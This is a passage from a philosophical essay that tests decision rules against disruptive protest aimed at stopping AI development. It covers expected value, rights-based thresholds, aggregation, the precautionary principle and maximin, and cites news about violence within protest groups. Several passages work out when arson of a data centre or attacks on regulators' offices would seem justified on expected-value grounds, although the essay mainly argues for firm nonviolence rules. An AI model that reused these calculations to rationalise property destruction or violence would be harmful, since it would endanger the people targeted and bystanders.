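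Rights also distinguish between kinds of harm that the formula treats alike. Someone who finds a door blocked loses some time and may get annoyed, but someone whom protesters threaten, injure or trap in a burning building loses things to which she has a much stronger claim. We don't normally let others take those things from her just because the total benefits outweigh the harms. Most people think that a great enough danger can override some rights, so anyone who relies on rights to limit disruption needs to explain how great the danger must be.

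Even a strict utilitarian has a reason to hold back, because she could be mistaken. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they consider how far this would help. Suppose an activist calculates that destroying a data centre would do $1 billion of damage and lower the probability of extinction by one in 10 million, a benefit of $8 billion. If she then allows for a backlash, giving a 55 per cent chance to the good effect and a 45 per cent chance to an equally large bad one, the expected benefit drops to $800 million, which is less than the damage.

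She should worry more about error as her plans become more drastic. Someone who compares many possible protests and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit is likely to pick one she has overrated. But this worry may not restrain her. If she counts future generations and sets L at 10²⁴ dollars, the same 55 per cent chance makes the fire look worth ten million times the damage. And if she is certain that she has the direction right, worry about error won't restrain her at all.

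One reason to follow a rule instead of doing a new calculation each time is that other people can exploit the calculation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that if you let a minute chance of a huge loss dominate your decisions, any mugger can manipulate you with a few unfounded claims about big numbers, and more people will try it once word gets around. A person with a firm policy of not paying is much harder to exploit.

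People with opposite fears can use the same reasoning. Suppose someone sincerely believes that advanced AI would prevent all of the world's 170,000 daily deaths. At $10 million a life, each day of delay costs $1.7 trillion. By the reasoning that justified the fire, he could do $1 billion of damage to the offices of AI regulators, or of Stop AI, if this had more than a 1 in 1,700 chance of bringing the technology forward by a day. Both sides would do better under a rule that forbids arson than under one that permits it to whoever estimates the largest benefit.

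A rule could forbid the act that would have saved everyone. But many more people will believe they are in that situation than really are, and they can't tell which group they belong to. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because only one member of a movement has to make the mistake. A rule also helps the other members notice when someone starts talking about weapons, because they don't first have to refute his estimate of the risk.

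### Where protest groups draw the line

Stop AI faced such a case in November 2025, in the week of OpenAI's lockdown. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the group said a senior member had allegedly made statements "renouncing nonviolence" and had assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. City Journal identified him as Sam Kirchner, the group's co-founder, and reported that others feared he would use a weapon against employees of companies pursuing superintelligence. He disappeared from his home. Police later responded to an emergency call about a man making threats near one of OpenAI's offices, but it was unclear whether he was Kirchner.

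AI protest groups again faced questions about violence in April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman. Kirchner was still missing. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Stop AI said it had removed both him and Reichstadter in 2025, that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism", and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence in both statements and actions.

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, sets a stricter limit by requiring its volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*, it condemned violence and threats "categorically". It also said that Kirchner and Reichstadter had founded Stop AI because PauseAI would not let them take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and blocking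 the way out.

Both rules have drawbacks. PauseAI's is easy to check, and a volunteer who would not cross a police cordon is unlikely to use a weapon, but the rule forbids even a harmless sit-in. Stop AI's rule permits the sit-in, but its members have to decide for themselves what counts as violence. Chaining a fire exit shut, for example, injures nobody unless there is an emergency. People also disagree about whether damaging property, such as an unattended computer, is violent.

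Some critics think the trouble starts with the belief that AI could cause human extinction, before any group writes a rule. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has supported Stop AI, had warned earlier in 2025 that people who fear extinction from AI might start talking about force or even targeted killings. Transformer reported that Torres mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. A Techdirt article likewise linked the threats attributed to Kirchner to apocalyptic talk about AI, and called for scrutiny of how abstract fears turn into threats against the people building it.

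One man's alleged threats are thin evidence that the belief makes people violent, since nearly all of the many people who hold it are peaceful. A belief also isn't false just because somebody might act on it badly. The critics have a better point about how activists explain their nonviolence. If a group tells its members that extinction is over 99 per cent likely and that they must do whatever would lower the odds, it gives a member who thinks violence would work a reason to use it. If the group also tells them that they have no right to hurt people because of their own forecast, that rule applies to him whatever he predicts.

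## Must the danger pass a threshold before others can be made to pay?

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. Threshold deontologists add that such an act can become permissible once enough is at stake. For example, if a courier has a right not to lose her morning to a protest, protesters can't infringe it just because they expect to do slightly more good than harm. But most people would let them infringe it to save a city.

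Lesser-evil justification has the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates it with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless an engineer diverts it onto a track where it will kill one workman. Even if she may divert it, the workman keeps his right not to be killed. Because he keeps it, the good achieved must be substantially greater than the harm, and many people think that someone would owe compensation for his death.

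### How much greater must the benefit be?

A lesser-evil justification adds a multiplier, k, to the expected-value test, to allow for the extra protection that a right provides:

d × L > k × C

With k at 1, this is the expected-value view. We can estimate how large k might be from cases about which people have firm opinions. If the engineer may divert the trolley, k is at most 5 in that case. McMahan's air strike, which would save 20 civilians and kill 10, is disproportionate, so k must be above 2. He also suggested that killing five people would be disproportionate as a means of saving 300, which puts k above 60 when the harm is a means. These cases all involve killing, and people's time probably deserves less protection than their lives. But a blockade uses obstruction as a means, so we will be strict and set k at 100.

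C has to include the harm to everyone who loses out. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, imagines a man who runs to save an infant at the edge of a cliff and knocks over a bystander, bruising his ribs. If the bystander is a surgeon who then can't operate, his patients' losses count too. Likewise, if the courier is carrying insulin, C includes the harm to the person waiting for it.

The imaginary blockade from the break-even calculation cost $50,000, so its expected benefit must now exceed $5 million. If L is 8 × 10¹⁶ dollars, the blockade has to lower the probability of extinction by one in 16 billion. Someone who puts that probability at 10 per cent need only believe that the blockade removes one part in 1.6 billion of the danger, or one part in 1.6 million if they put it at 0.01 per cent.

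Raising the multiplier k to a million would make the test much harder to pass, but it would also forbid obvious rescues, such as breaking a stranger's $50 window to save a child. A life valued at $10 million is worth only 200,000 times as much as the window. So if we discount extinction only by its probability, no believable multiplier gives much protection against people who think their protest is even slightly effective.

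The multiplier matters more to a protester who is unsure whether her blockade helps at all. Without it, the chance of helping had to exceed the chance of harm by only 0.06 percentage points when the blockade could lower or raise the risk by one in a billion. With k at 100, the gap has to exceed 6.25 points. The slightly optimistic protester, whose gap was 10 points, still passes. A protester with a gap of 4 points would fail, although her expected benefit would be 64 times the cost. A multiplier therefore requires some real evidence that protests help more than they backfire. The required gap shrinks as the possible effects grow, to about 0.6 points if they are ten times as large.

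A multiplier can also require people to accept a lower chance of success. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, describes ten attackers who are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving all 100. Or he can kill one and save all 100 for certain, but two bystanders will die as a side effect. McMahan thinks the rescuer must accept the 99 per cent chance. Someone who only counted innocent deaths would agree, since a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 people is an expected loss of one. If the chance were 95 per cent, the expected loss would be five, and simple counting would favour killing the two bystanders. With a multiplier of 3 or more, it would still be wrong to kill them.

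### Force against a threat that may never come

In these calculations, a one in a billion chance of saving eight billion people counts as much as the certainty of saving eight. Philosophers who study self-defence disagree about whether to treat uncertain threats this way.

Vallentyne, in *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, accepts multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. A 30 per cent chance of 10 units of harm and a 70 per cent chance of five therefore count as 6.5. He considers a man about to turn on a light who could not have known that the switch will set off a bomb. The explosion would do 10 units of harm to a woman nearby, who can reduce her loss to one unit by doing two units of harm to the man. Vallentyne allows her to inflict at most two units, because that option produces the smallest total harm to the two of them. If the man were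 responsible for the harm, Vallentyne would raise the limit by the 10 units the man was going to cause, to 12.

On this view, an attack doesn't have to be likely or imminent. A 1 per cent chance of harm ten years from now can justify some force, and a small chance of a great enough harm can justify lethal force. Vallentyne sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90 per cent likely to attack in two minutes and someone equally likely to attack in two years, although two years usually leaves time for gentler measures. He acknowledges that many people find this implausible, but thinks common sense is wrong here. If he is right, Kaufmyn's estimate of one to three years does not in itself count against what she did.

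The reasoning becomes alarming when we apply it to extinction. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, which would outweigh almost anything done to the person responsible. But Vallentyne requires that force lower the expected harm and that nothing gentler work as well. Attacking someone would probably fail the first requirement, since it could easily discredit the cause and make regulation less likely, and it may fail the second, since lobbying might work as well. He also suggests that, because we know so little, it may be best in practice to limit defensive force to attacks that are imminent, very likely or already under way.

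His principle doesn't justify any harm to the courier, because he believes in a near-absolute prohibition on harming innocent bystanders. But the prohibition covers only harms that result from infringing someone's rights. If you take the last seat on a bus, the next passenger has to stand, but she had no right to that seat. A courier who has to squeeze past a crowd may be in the same position, but chaining a door she was entitled to use infringes her rights.

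Another difficulty is that Vallentyne means objective probabilities, which depend on how the world really is. If everything that happens is already determined, they are all zero or one. A researcher who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction is mostly describing her own ignorance, and the objective probability might be zero. Seth Lazar, in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), instead asks what a reasonable person with the available evidence would believe. In one of his examples, a man shoots an attacker dead, unaware that a hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. The killing was necessary given the evidence, though not given all the facts. Lazar thinks we are mostly interested in the evidence, because there is nearly always a less deadly option that the defender would have used had he known about it. A protester can apply this standard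 even though she can't find out the objective probability of extinction.

Rodin doubts that a lower probability of harm always reduces the force we may use to prevent it. If your faulty watering system is certain to do $100 of damage to my carpet, I may do $100 of damage to the system to stop it. If the chance of a leak is only 10 per cent, I may do less. But if someone is playing Russian roulette with another person's life, and one of the gun's ten chambers holds a bullet, lethal force seems permissible even though the victim would probably survive. Rodin explains the difference by saying that money can make up for a ruined carpet but not for a death. He therefore thinks that the probability of a threat to life may only have to pass a threshold, whereas the damage we may do to protect property should rise and fall with the probability.

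The gun's one loaded chamber in ten matches the median researcher's answer about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. That doesn't mean protesters may respond to AI as they would to the gun, because grabbing the gun removes the whole danger and a blockade removes almost none of it. Rodin lists the probability of the threat and the probability that the defence will work as separate considerations. A one in ten danger may justify *some* defence, but a one in 10 billion chance of averting that danger is far too low. The gunman is also liable to defensive harm, unlike the courier.

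*Subjective proportionality* (Tomlin, 2019) argues that comparing expected harm with expected good is flawed, and begins to develop a more sophisticated account. A burglary shows one way the comparison can go wrong. Suppose a householder thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an intruder has come to kill her and a 60 per cent chance that he has come to steal $20 million of jewels. If a life is valued at $10 million, preventing the possible theft adds $12 million to the expected benefit of shooting him, which is more than the value of his life. Yet most of us think nobody may kill a thief to save jewels, however valuable they are. If so, the jewels shouldn't count towards the case for shooting. Similarly, people planning an act that might kill someone couldn't justify it by adding the jobs that a slower AI industry might preserve to the lives the act might save.

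Uncertainty can also affect how much protection a person has. Imagine an executive who is liable to lose an hour if her company's AI is dangerous, but is an ordinary bystander if it is safe. Her loss would need no extra margin in the first case and a margin of 100 in the second. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, the average multiplier is

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 100) = 90.1

so protesters should treat her almost as they treat the courier. At 80 per cent, the average falls to about 21. A low probability then weakens the protesters' case twice, by reducing the expected benefit and by increasing the weight of the executive's loss. This assumes that only a real danger makes her liable, which is itself open to dispute.

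### Can small burdens and small chances add up?

We set C at $50,000 by adding together 300 people's losses. T. M. Scanlon argues against this kind of addition with a famous example. Equipment at a television station has fallen on a technician and is giving him painful shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should, however many millions are watching, because no viewer's loss is remotely as bad as the technician's suffering.

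Frances Kamm argues that if we can either save one stranger's life, or save a different stranger's life and also spare a third person a sore throat, the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Alex Voorhoeve allows us to add up smaller claims, but only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. On his view, enough people losing a leg might together outweigh one death, but no number of sore throats could. This is called limited aggregation, and Tomlin discusses it in the chapter "Killing vs Headaches" of *Violence in Proportion*.

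How we count the burdens of a protest depends on whether the people who bear them are liable. Rodin points out that we add up harms to bystanders but not harms to liable attackers. If fifty villains attack one victim, each is still liable to be killed. By the same reasoning, protesters would have to add up the mornings lost by 300 bystanders, but could compare each liable person's loss with the danger separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find it hard to accept that there is no limit on how many attackers a defender may kill, particularly if the attackers are not fully to blame.

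Limited aggregation would favour the protesters if their blockade saved someone's life, since a lost morning is trivial by comparison. But a blockade that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion adds only that much to each person's chance of survival. For someone with 40 years left to live, this is worth about an eighth of a second of life expectancy. A courier who waits two hours at the door loses more than 50,000 times as much. If trivial gains can't add up to outweigh a serious loss, the blockade is wrong, even though the gains to eight billion people total 32 years and the 300 people delayed lose only 25 days between them.

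### Before or after the outcome?

That argument compares people's claims ex ante, meaning before anyone knows the outcome. We could instead compare them ex post, by what each person would gain or lose once the outcome is known. If the blockade averts extinction, billions of people keep their lives, and nobody could seriously complain about losing a morning. If it achieves nothing, the courier has lost two hours and nobody has gained even an eighth of a second.

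Judging people's claims only by their prospects before the outcome is known would rule out some sensible public-health measures. Suppose installing a new filter on factory chimneys takes two hours from each of 300 workers and lowers the risk of death for each of 100 million people by one in 10 million. Each person gains about two minutes of life expectancy, far less than the two hours each worker loses. But the filter saves ten lives on average, and it would be absurd to reject it because the individual gains are so small.

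Two reasons could explain why the filter is justified. One is that ten expected lives are worth 600 hours of work. The blockade would then have a similar justification, since its one in 10 billion chance of saving eight billion people amounts to 0.8 expected lives for the same number of hours. The other is that the filter will almost certainly save somebody. Different people's risks from pollution are largely independent, so with ten deaths prevented on average, the chance that the filter saves no one is less than one in 20,000. Extinction would kill everyone together, so the blockade can only save everyone or no one, and it will almost certainly save no one.

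But that difference can't be decisive. Closing a road for two hours to inspect a dam would be justified if it had a one in 1,000 chance of saving a town of a million people, even though it would probably save nobody. It is harder to say whether a one in 10 billion chance is too small to count in the same way, and treating it as too small would again raise the problems with ignoring tiny probabilities.

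Defenders of the blockade can't avoid this by treating every possible death as an overriding claim, however improbable. Driving to the shops instead of walking saves a little time and carries a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. If no amount of time could outweigh that risk, nearly all driving would be wrong. We have to discount people's claims by probability somehow, and once we do, an individual's claim to a blockade becomes minute. The courier's best objection is therefore that nobody has a strong claim to make her wait, and the protesters' best answer is the filter, which shows that people may sometimes impose a real burden on others for the sake of many minute chances.

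### Are thresholds arbitrary?

One might ask why k should be 100 rather than 90 or 110. Vallentyne faces a similar objection to raising the limit on defensive harm by exactly the amount for which the attacker is responsible. He admits that he has "no compelling answer", but thinks 100 per cent is more plausible than 50 or 300 per cent. He also observes that people who appeal to proportionality without specifying what it requires don't confront the problem.

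The only similarly natural value for k is 1, but that isn't neutral. It would allow protesters to impose $50,000 of costs on bystanders for an expected benefit of $50,001, as if the bystanders' rights made no difference. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, starts from a moral presumption against harming people, which would be very weak if a one-dollar surplus could override it. Anyone who believes in such rights should require the benefit to exceed the cost by some margin, even if it is hard to say how large.

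The best reply to the charge that a threshold is arbitrary is that a vague boundary can still be useful. No exact temperature makes a bath too hot, but boiling water is certainly too hot. A blockade whose expected benefit is 1.1 times the harm it causes clearly lacks a lesser-evil justification, and one at 8,000 times clearly has a large enough margin. Our example, at 160 times, is closer to the doubtful range. This would be a serious weakness if calculating expected value were a reliable alternative, but that calculation depends on a guess about backlash.

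Critics also find it strange that a tiny change in the facts can make a forbidden act permissible. With a margin, this isn't very strange. The reasons for the blockade get stronger as its expected benefit rises, until they outweigh the courier's right. Whenever two considerations are close to that point, a small change can determine which one prevails.

A fixed minimum probability is harder to defend, because slightly revising a forecast could remove the protesters' whole case. Lazar raises a similar worry about requiring a fixed chance of success in self-defence. He thinks a bare statistical cut-off is arbitrary, though perhaps useful as a rule of thumb. He considers letting proportionality determine how high a chance of success a defender may seek, which would make the threshold depend on what is at stake and turn it back into a margin.

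A minimum standard of *evidence* is easier to justify, since it rules out the man who blocks a bridge because of a dream.

### Two hours, a week and a fire

Suppose the $50,000 blockade lasts two hours. In a week-long version, the same 300 people each lose 40 working hours, at $50 an hour, and the police spend $400,000, for a total of $1 million. The last case is a fire that destroys $1 billion of computers and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a firefighter. The table gives the smallest reduction in the probability of extinction that would justify each act. The figures for limited aggregation before the outcome are based on adding up small gains only if each is worth at least a tenth of the largest loss that any one person bears.

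| | Expected value (k = 1) | Lesser evil (k = 100) | Limited aggregation, before the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour blockade | one in 1.6 trillion | one in 16 billion | one in a million |
| Week-long blockade | one in 80 billion | one in 800 million | one in 50,000 |
| Fire | one in 80 million | one in 800,000 | one in 10,000 |

If the two-hour blockade lowers the risk by one in 10 billion, as the slightly optimistic protester believes, it passes the lesser-evil test but falls short of the threshold set by limited aggregation by a factor of 10,000. If we judge claims after the outcome, the blockade passes if and only if it averts extinction, so the protesters still have to decide how much weight to give a tiny chance of success.

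For the week-long blockade, a one in 10 billion reduction in risk is enough on the expected-value view but not with a multiplier of 100. Protesters also have to justify the extra days separately. McMahan suggests treating the less harmful option as the default and asking whether the extra harm is proportionate to the extra benefit. Staying for a week costs $950,000 more than leaving after two hours, so with a multiplier of 100 it must lower the risk by about a further one in 840 million. If reporters mostly come on the first morning, the remaining days may add very little benefit. A week without pay could also leave a bystander unable to pay her rent, which would give her a much more serious claim than losing a morning would.

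The multiplier is a weaker argument against the fire. To justify it, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 10 per cent would have to believe that the fire removes one part in 80,000 of the danger, which a convinced activist might well believe. Likely backlash is a better reason to expect the fire to fail the test. Limited aggregation gives an odd result for the property loss. If ten million shareholders split the $1 billion loss, each loses $100, the same as the courier. The much stricter figure in the table comes entirely from the danger to the firefighter, whose one in 1,000 risk of death is valued at $10,000.

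In the expected-value calculation, that $10,000 is negligible next to the $1 billion of damage. Rodin's distinction between what money can and can't replace suggests that we shouldn't treat it as negligible, because an insurer can pay for the computers but nobody can compensate the firefighter for his death. Rodin uses the distinction to explain why we are so reluctant to accept a lesser-evil justification for intentionally killing or gravely injuring someone, and he thinks it may also support stricter limits on unintended deaths in war.

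## Do the precautionary principle and maximin support disruptive protest?

The expected-value and threshold tests both need an estimate of how much a protest lowers the risk of extinction, and nobody has a reliable one. Precautionary rules are meant to let people decide without that estimate. They were developed partly because regulators had often waited too long for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Waiting for proof makes even less sense with extinction, since nobody would be left to act on it.

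### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle is a family of rules, most of which specify a kind of harm, a level of evidence that the harm may happen, and a response.

The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread Conference. This version covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, requires precautionary measures, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

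The weak version helps AI protesters somewhat. If a company opposes regulation because nobody has proved that superintelligence would kill people, protesters can reply that nobody could prove this beforehand, and that governments often act without such proof. But this doesn't show that a blockade is a good response. Similarly, a patient shouldn't ignore a suspicious mole just because it may be harmless, but it doesn't follow that she should have any particular treatment.

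In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose for the principle. They argue that weak versions are true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions are incoherent, since precautions are themselves risky.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. One of his examples is a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100, and would cost over $200 million a year. But spending that much could itself cause as many as 30 deaths, because it would leave people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy.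 Applied consistently, the strong version would forbid both imposing the limit and rejecting it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at one danger at a time.

A blockade has the same problem. It might provoke a backlash that makes regulation less likely, and a chained exit could trap someone in a fire. Under the Wingspread version, the people planning the blockade would have to prove that it was safe.

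Steel answers the charge that the precautionary principle is incoherent by requiring precautions to be proportionate, which for him means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring, among the precautions that pass this test, those with smaller downsides. An invasion meant to prevent one possible catastrophe, for example, can easily cause another, so the version of the principle used to justify it may also count against it. If no version could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the precautionary principle could not justify it.

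To apply the precautionary principle to a blockade, we have to decide how much evidence of harm is enough. If a plausible story is enough, the principle rules out the technology because AI might be catastrophic, but it also rules out the blockade because blockades might discredit everyone who warns about AI. If we require good evidence, the risk of backlash may no longer count, since nobody has shown that a blockade would raise the risk of extinction. But the danger from AI then has to meet the same standard, and experts disagree about whether it does.

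Suppose it does, and the blockade passes the consistency test. Efficiency then favours less disruptive measures, such as a protest that leaves the entrance open. The protesters could say that this would do less good, but they would need evidence of how much good the blockade does.

Sunstein (2006) later proposed his own version of the principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which supports precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. Because this version covers only catastrophes, lesser harms, such as a lost morning, no longer trigger it. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of avoiding a catastrophic loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability.

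The point about politicians applies fairly well to disruptive protest, because a protest can make delay unpleasant for them today. But a narrower precautionary principle doesn't help if both acting and not acting could end in catastrophe, which is also the main difficulty for maximin.

### Maximin and Rawls's three conditions

Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and we don't need to know how likely any of the outcomes are. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gets you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who follows maximin chooses B, which seems wise if they have no idea how likely the bullet is.

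In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) gives an example in which maximin goes badly wrong. A New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she has to fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires her to stay, however safe the flight and however good the job. For the same reason, she could never cross a street. Harsanyi objects that it is irrational to base a decision entirely on a possible misfortune, however unlikely it is.

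The political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Harsanyi was attacking, did not recommend maximin for everyday choices. He thought it reasonable mainly when three conditions hold together:

- we can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them;
- we care very little about what we might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options it rejects have outcomes that we could hardly accept.

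Gardiner turned this into a "core precautionary principle", under which we should take the precaution that avoids the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold. He added that we should consider only realistic outcomes. Without that filter, the principle would require us to give in to any threat, however implausible, if the threatened outcome were bad enough, as in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. Sunstein finds the filter puzzling, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already involves a judgement about its probability.

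The Chicago job doesn't meet Rawls's conditions. Airlines have safety records, and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi's example therefore refutes maximin as a general rule but not Gardiner's restricted version.

The restricted version may be of little use because it settles only easy cases. Steel observes that many decision rules agree we should take a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has almost no drawbacks. Gardiner's principle then gives us little help when precautions have serious drawbacks or are unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match them better.

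### Should society build superintelligence?

Superintelligence seems a better case for maximin than a flight to Chicago, because it has no safety record from which to estimate the risk. Sunstein compares such choices to drawing a ball from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of blue and green balls, where a blue ball wins you $1,000 and a green one costs you $1,000. He asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no basis for an answer.

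Suppose the world's governments can either let developers build superintelligence or ban it for good.

| | It would kill everyone | It would be safe, and people can survive without it | It would be safe, and people would die out without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | Extinction | Great benefits | Great benefits |
| Ban it | Life much as it is now | Life much as it is now | Extinction |

If we leave out the last column, maximin favours the ban, because the ban's worst outcome is life much as it is now. If we include it, both choices could end in extinction, so their worst outcomes are equally bad. That column would describe our world if, for example, someone were going to release an engineered virus that only a superintelligence could stop. A ban could also end in extinction if a less careful developer ignored it.

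The answer depends on which outcomes are realistic. If a ban lasted only two years, another catastrophe that only AI could prevent would be hard to take seriously. The permanent ban that Stop AI wants would still be in force during every future danger, so such a catastrophe is much harder to dismiss. Maximin therefore gives more support to a ban that ends once developers can build the technology safely than to a permanent one. A pause with a fixed end date only postpones the danger from AI, unless people use the time to reduce it.

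Rawls's condition about gains is also hard to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A healthy 30-year-old might be content with life as it is now, but some people would care very much about those gains, such as those with an incurable disease, whose guaranteed minimum is an early death.

The condition about probabilities is in doubt too. Someone who puts the risk of extinction between 1 and 30 per cent is unsure, but not completely ignorant. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and suggests checking whether a measure would be worthwhile throughout the range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, we should adopt it wherever in that range they fall.

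The same check doesn't settle whether to delay AI. If AI would prevent all deaths, a one-year delay could well be worthwhile at a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, but at 1 per cent the delay would have to remove four-fifths of that risk to be worthwhile.

Maximin also becomes very expensive when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser disasters, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for a lesser disaster that was very likely. Efforts to prevent catastrophes from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change would all draw on the same money and attention.

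Even so, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what we would lose by avoiding it. We can often answer both roughly without probabilities. For superintelligence, the worst case is as bad as can be, so the dispute is mostly about what we would lose from a ban.

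### Should a protester block the door?

Even if society should ban superintelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone should block OpenAI's door. Only governments can impose a ban, and extinction remains possible whether or not a protester sits in front of the door.

| | The blockade would prevent extinction | People survive either way | Everyone dies either way | The blockade would cause extinction |
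|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the door | Survival, with some lost mornings | Survival, with some lost mornings | Extinction, with some lost mornings | Extinction, with some lost mornings |
| Stay away | Extinction | Survival | Extinction | Survival |

The worst outcome in both rows is that everyone dies. If the lost mornings make extinction no worse, the worst cases are equal, and maximin gives the protester no reason to choose one option over the other. If they make it even slightly worse, then under maximin she must stay at home, because extinction without the lost mornings is the less bad of the two worst cases.

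We could break the tie by looking beyond the worst case. Harsanyi mentions a rule that Rawls used for comparing societies, under which we compare the second worst-off people if the worst-off fare equally well in both, and so on. If we compare the table's rows this way, the two extinctions in each row cancel out. That leaves survival with lost mornings against survival without them, so staying away ranks higher.

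If the blockade could not cause extinction, the last column no longer applies. Staying away then has two outcomes in which everyone dies and blocking has only one, so blocking wins the tie-break. The result again depends on whether the blockade could backfire.

The result also depends on how we divide the table into columns, even if nothing about the protest changes. If we split the last column into one for a public backlash and one for a careless rival taking the lead, the top row would contain another extinction, and the blockade would come out worse by far more than a few mornings. If we instead split the column in which the blockade succeeds, the blockade would come out ahead.

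The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with much the same structure, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, or the lake might recover by itself, or it might die whatever anyone does. The chemical would harm animals that drink from the lake. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5. If people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, the total is −17. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Hansson accepts this and thinks it is the precautionary choice.

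People who want to save the lake may prefer another rule, minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what you got and the best you could have got in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical needlessly brings a regret of 5. Doing nothing when the chemical would have saved the lake brings a regret of 7, the difference between −12 and −5. Under this rule, we should add the chemical, because 5 is less than 7.

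For a protester who is sure that her blockade can't backfire, minimax regret gives a similar answer. If she blocks the door and achieves nothing, her regret is the $50,000 that our imaginary blockade costs. If she stays away when the blockade would have saved everyone, her regret is almost the whole value of eight billion lives.

But if the blockade could also cause extinction, the two largest regrets are nearly equal. With L for the loss from extinction and C for the cost of the blockade, they are

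- blocking the door when that causes extinction: L + C
- staying away when blocking would have prevented it: L − C

Under minimax regret, blocking is worse by 2C, or $100,000. The fate of humanity cancels out, so the decision depends only on the inconvenience. This would be true even if the blockade were a thousand times more likely to help than to harm, because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

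If we use Gardiner's filter to drop the column in which the blockade causes extinction as unrealistic, we should also ask whether it is realistic that one blockade would prevent extinction. The slightly optimistic protester put the blockade's net effect at one in 10 billion. It would be strange to count such a remote possibility because it helps her case while ignoring a similar one that hurts it.

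Martin Peterson, also a philosopher, proposes another version of precaution, which rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some limit. This version would do no better, because a protester who took it literally would have to rule out both blocking the door and staying away.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes risk aversion from ambiguity aversion, either of which could lie behind the precautionary principle and maximin. Ambiguity aversion means that if we can't assign sharp probabilities, we should decide as if they were unfavourable. This makes sense of fearing AI when experts can't agree on how dangerous it is. But the effect of a blockade is ambiguous too. An ambiguity-averse protester who can't tell whether a blockade would raise or lower the probability of extinction has to act as if it will raise it.

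If she had good evidence that the blockade would lower the risk by between one in 10 billion and one in a billion, she could pessimistically assume the smallest reduction and still go ahead, because even that would be worth $8 million, far more than $50,000. So she can be cautious about AI and still block the door, but only if she is confident that blocking it helps.

A protester may object that she isn't choosing between these two rows alone, because she is trying to get society to choose the ban. That is a sensible reason to protest, but it makes the blockade worthwhile only to the extent that the blockade makes a ban more likely. Neither maximin nor the precautionary principle provides a way to estimate that effect.

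### Who has to prove what?

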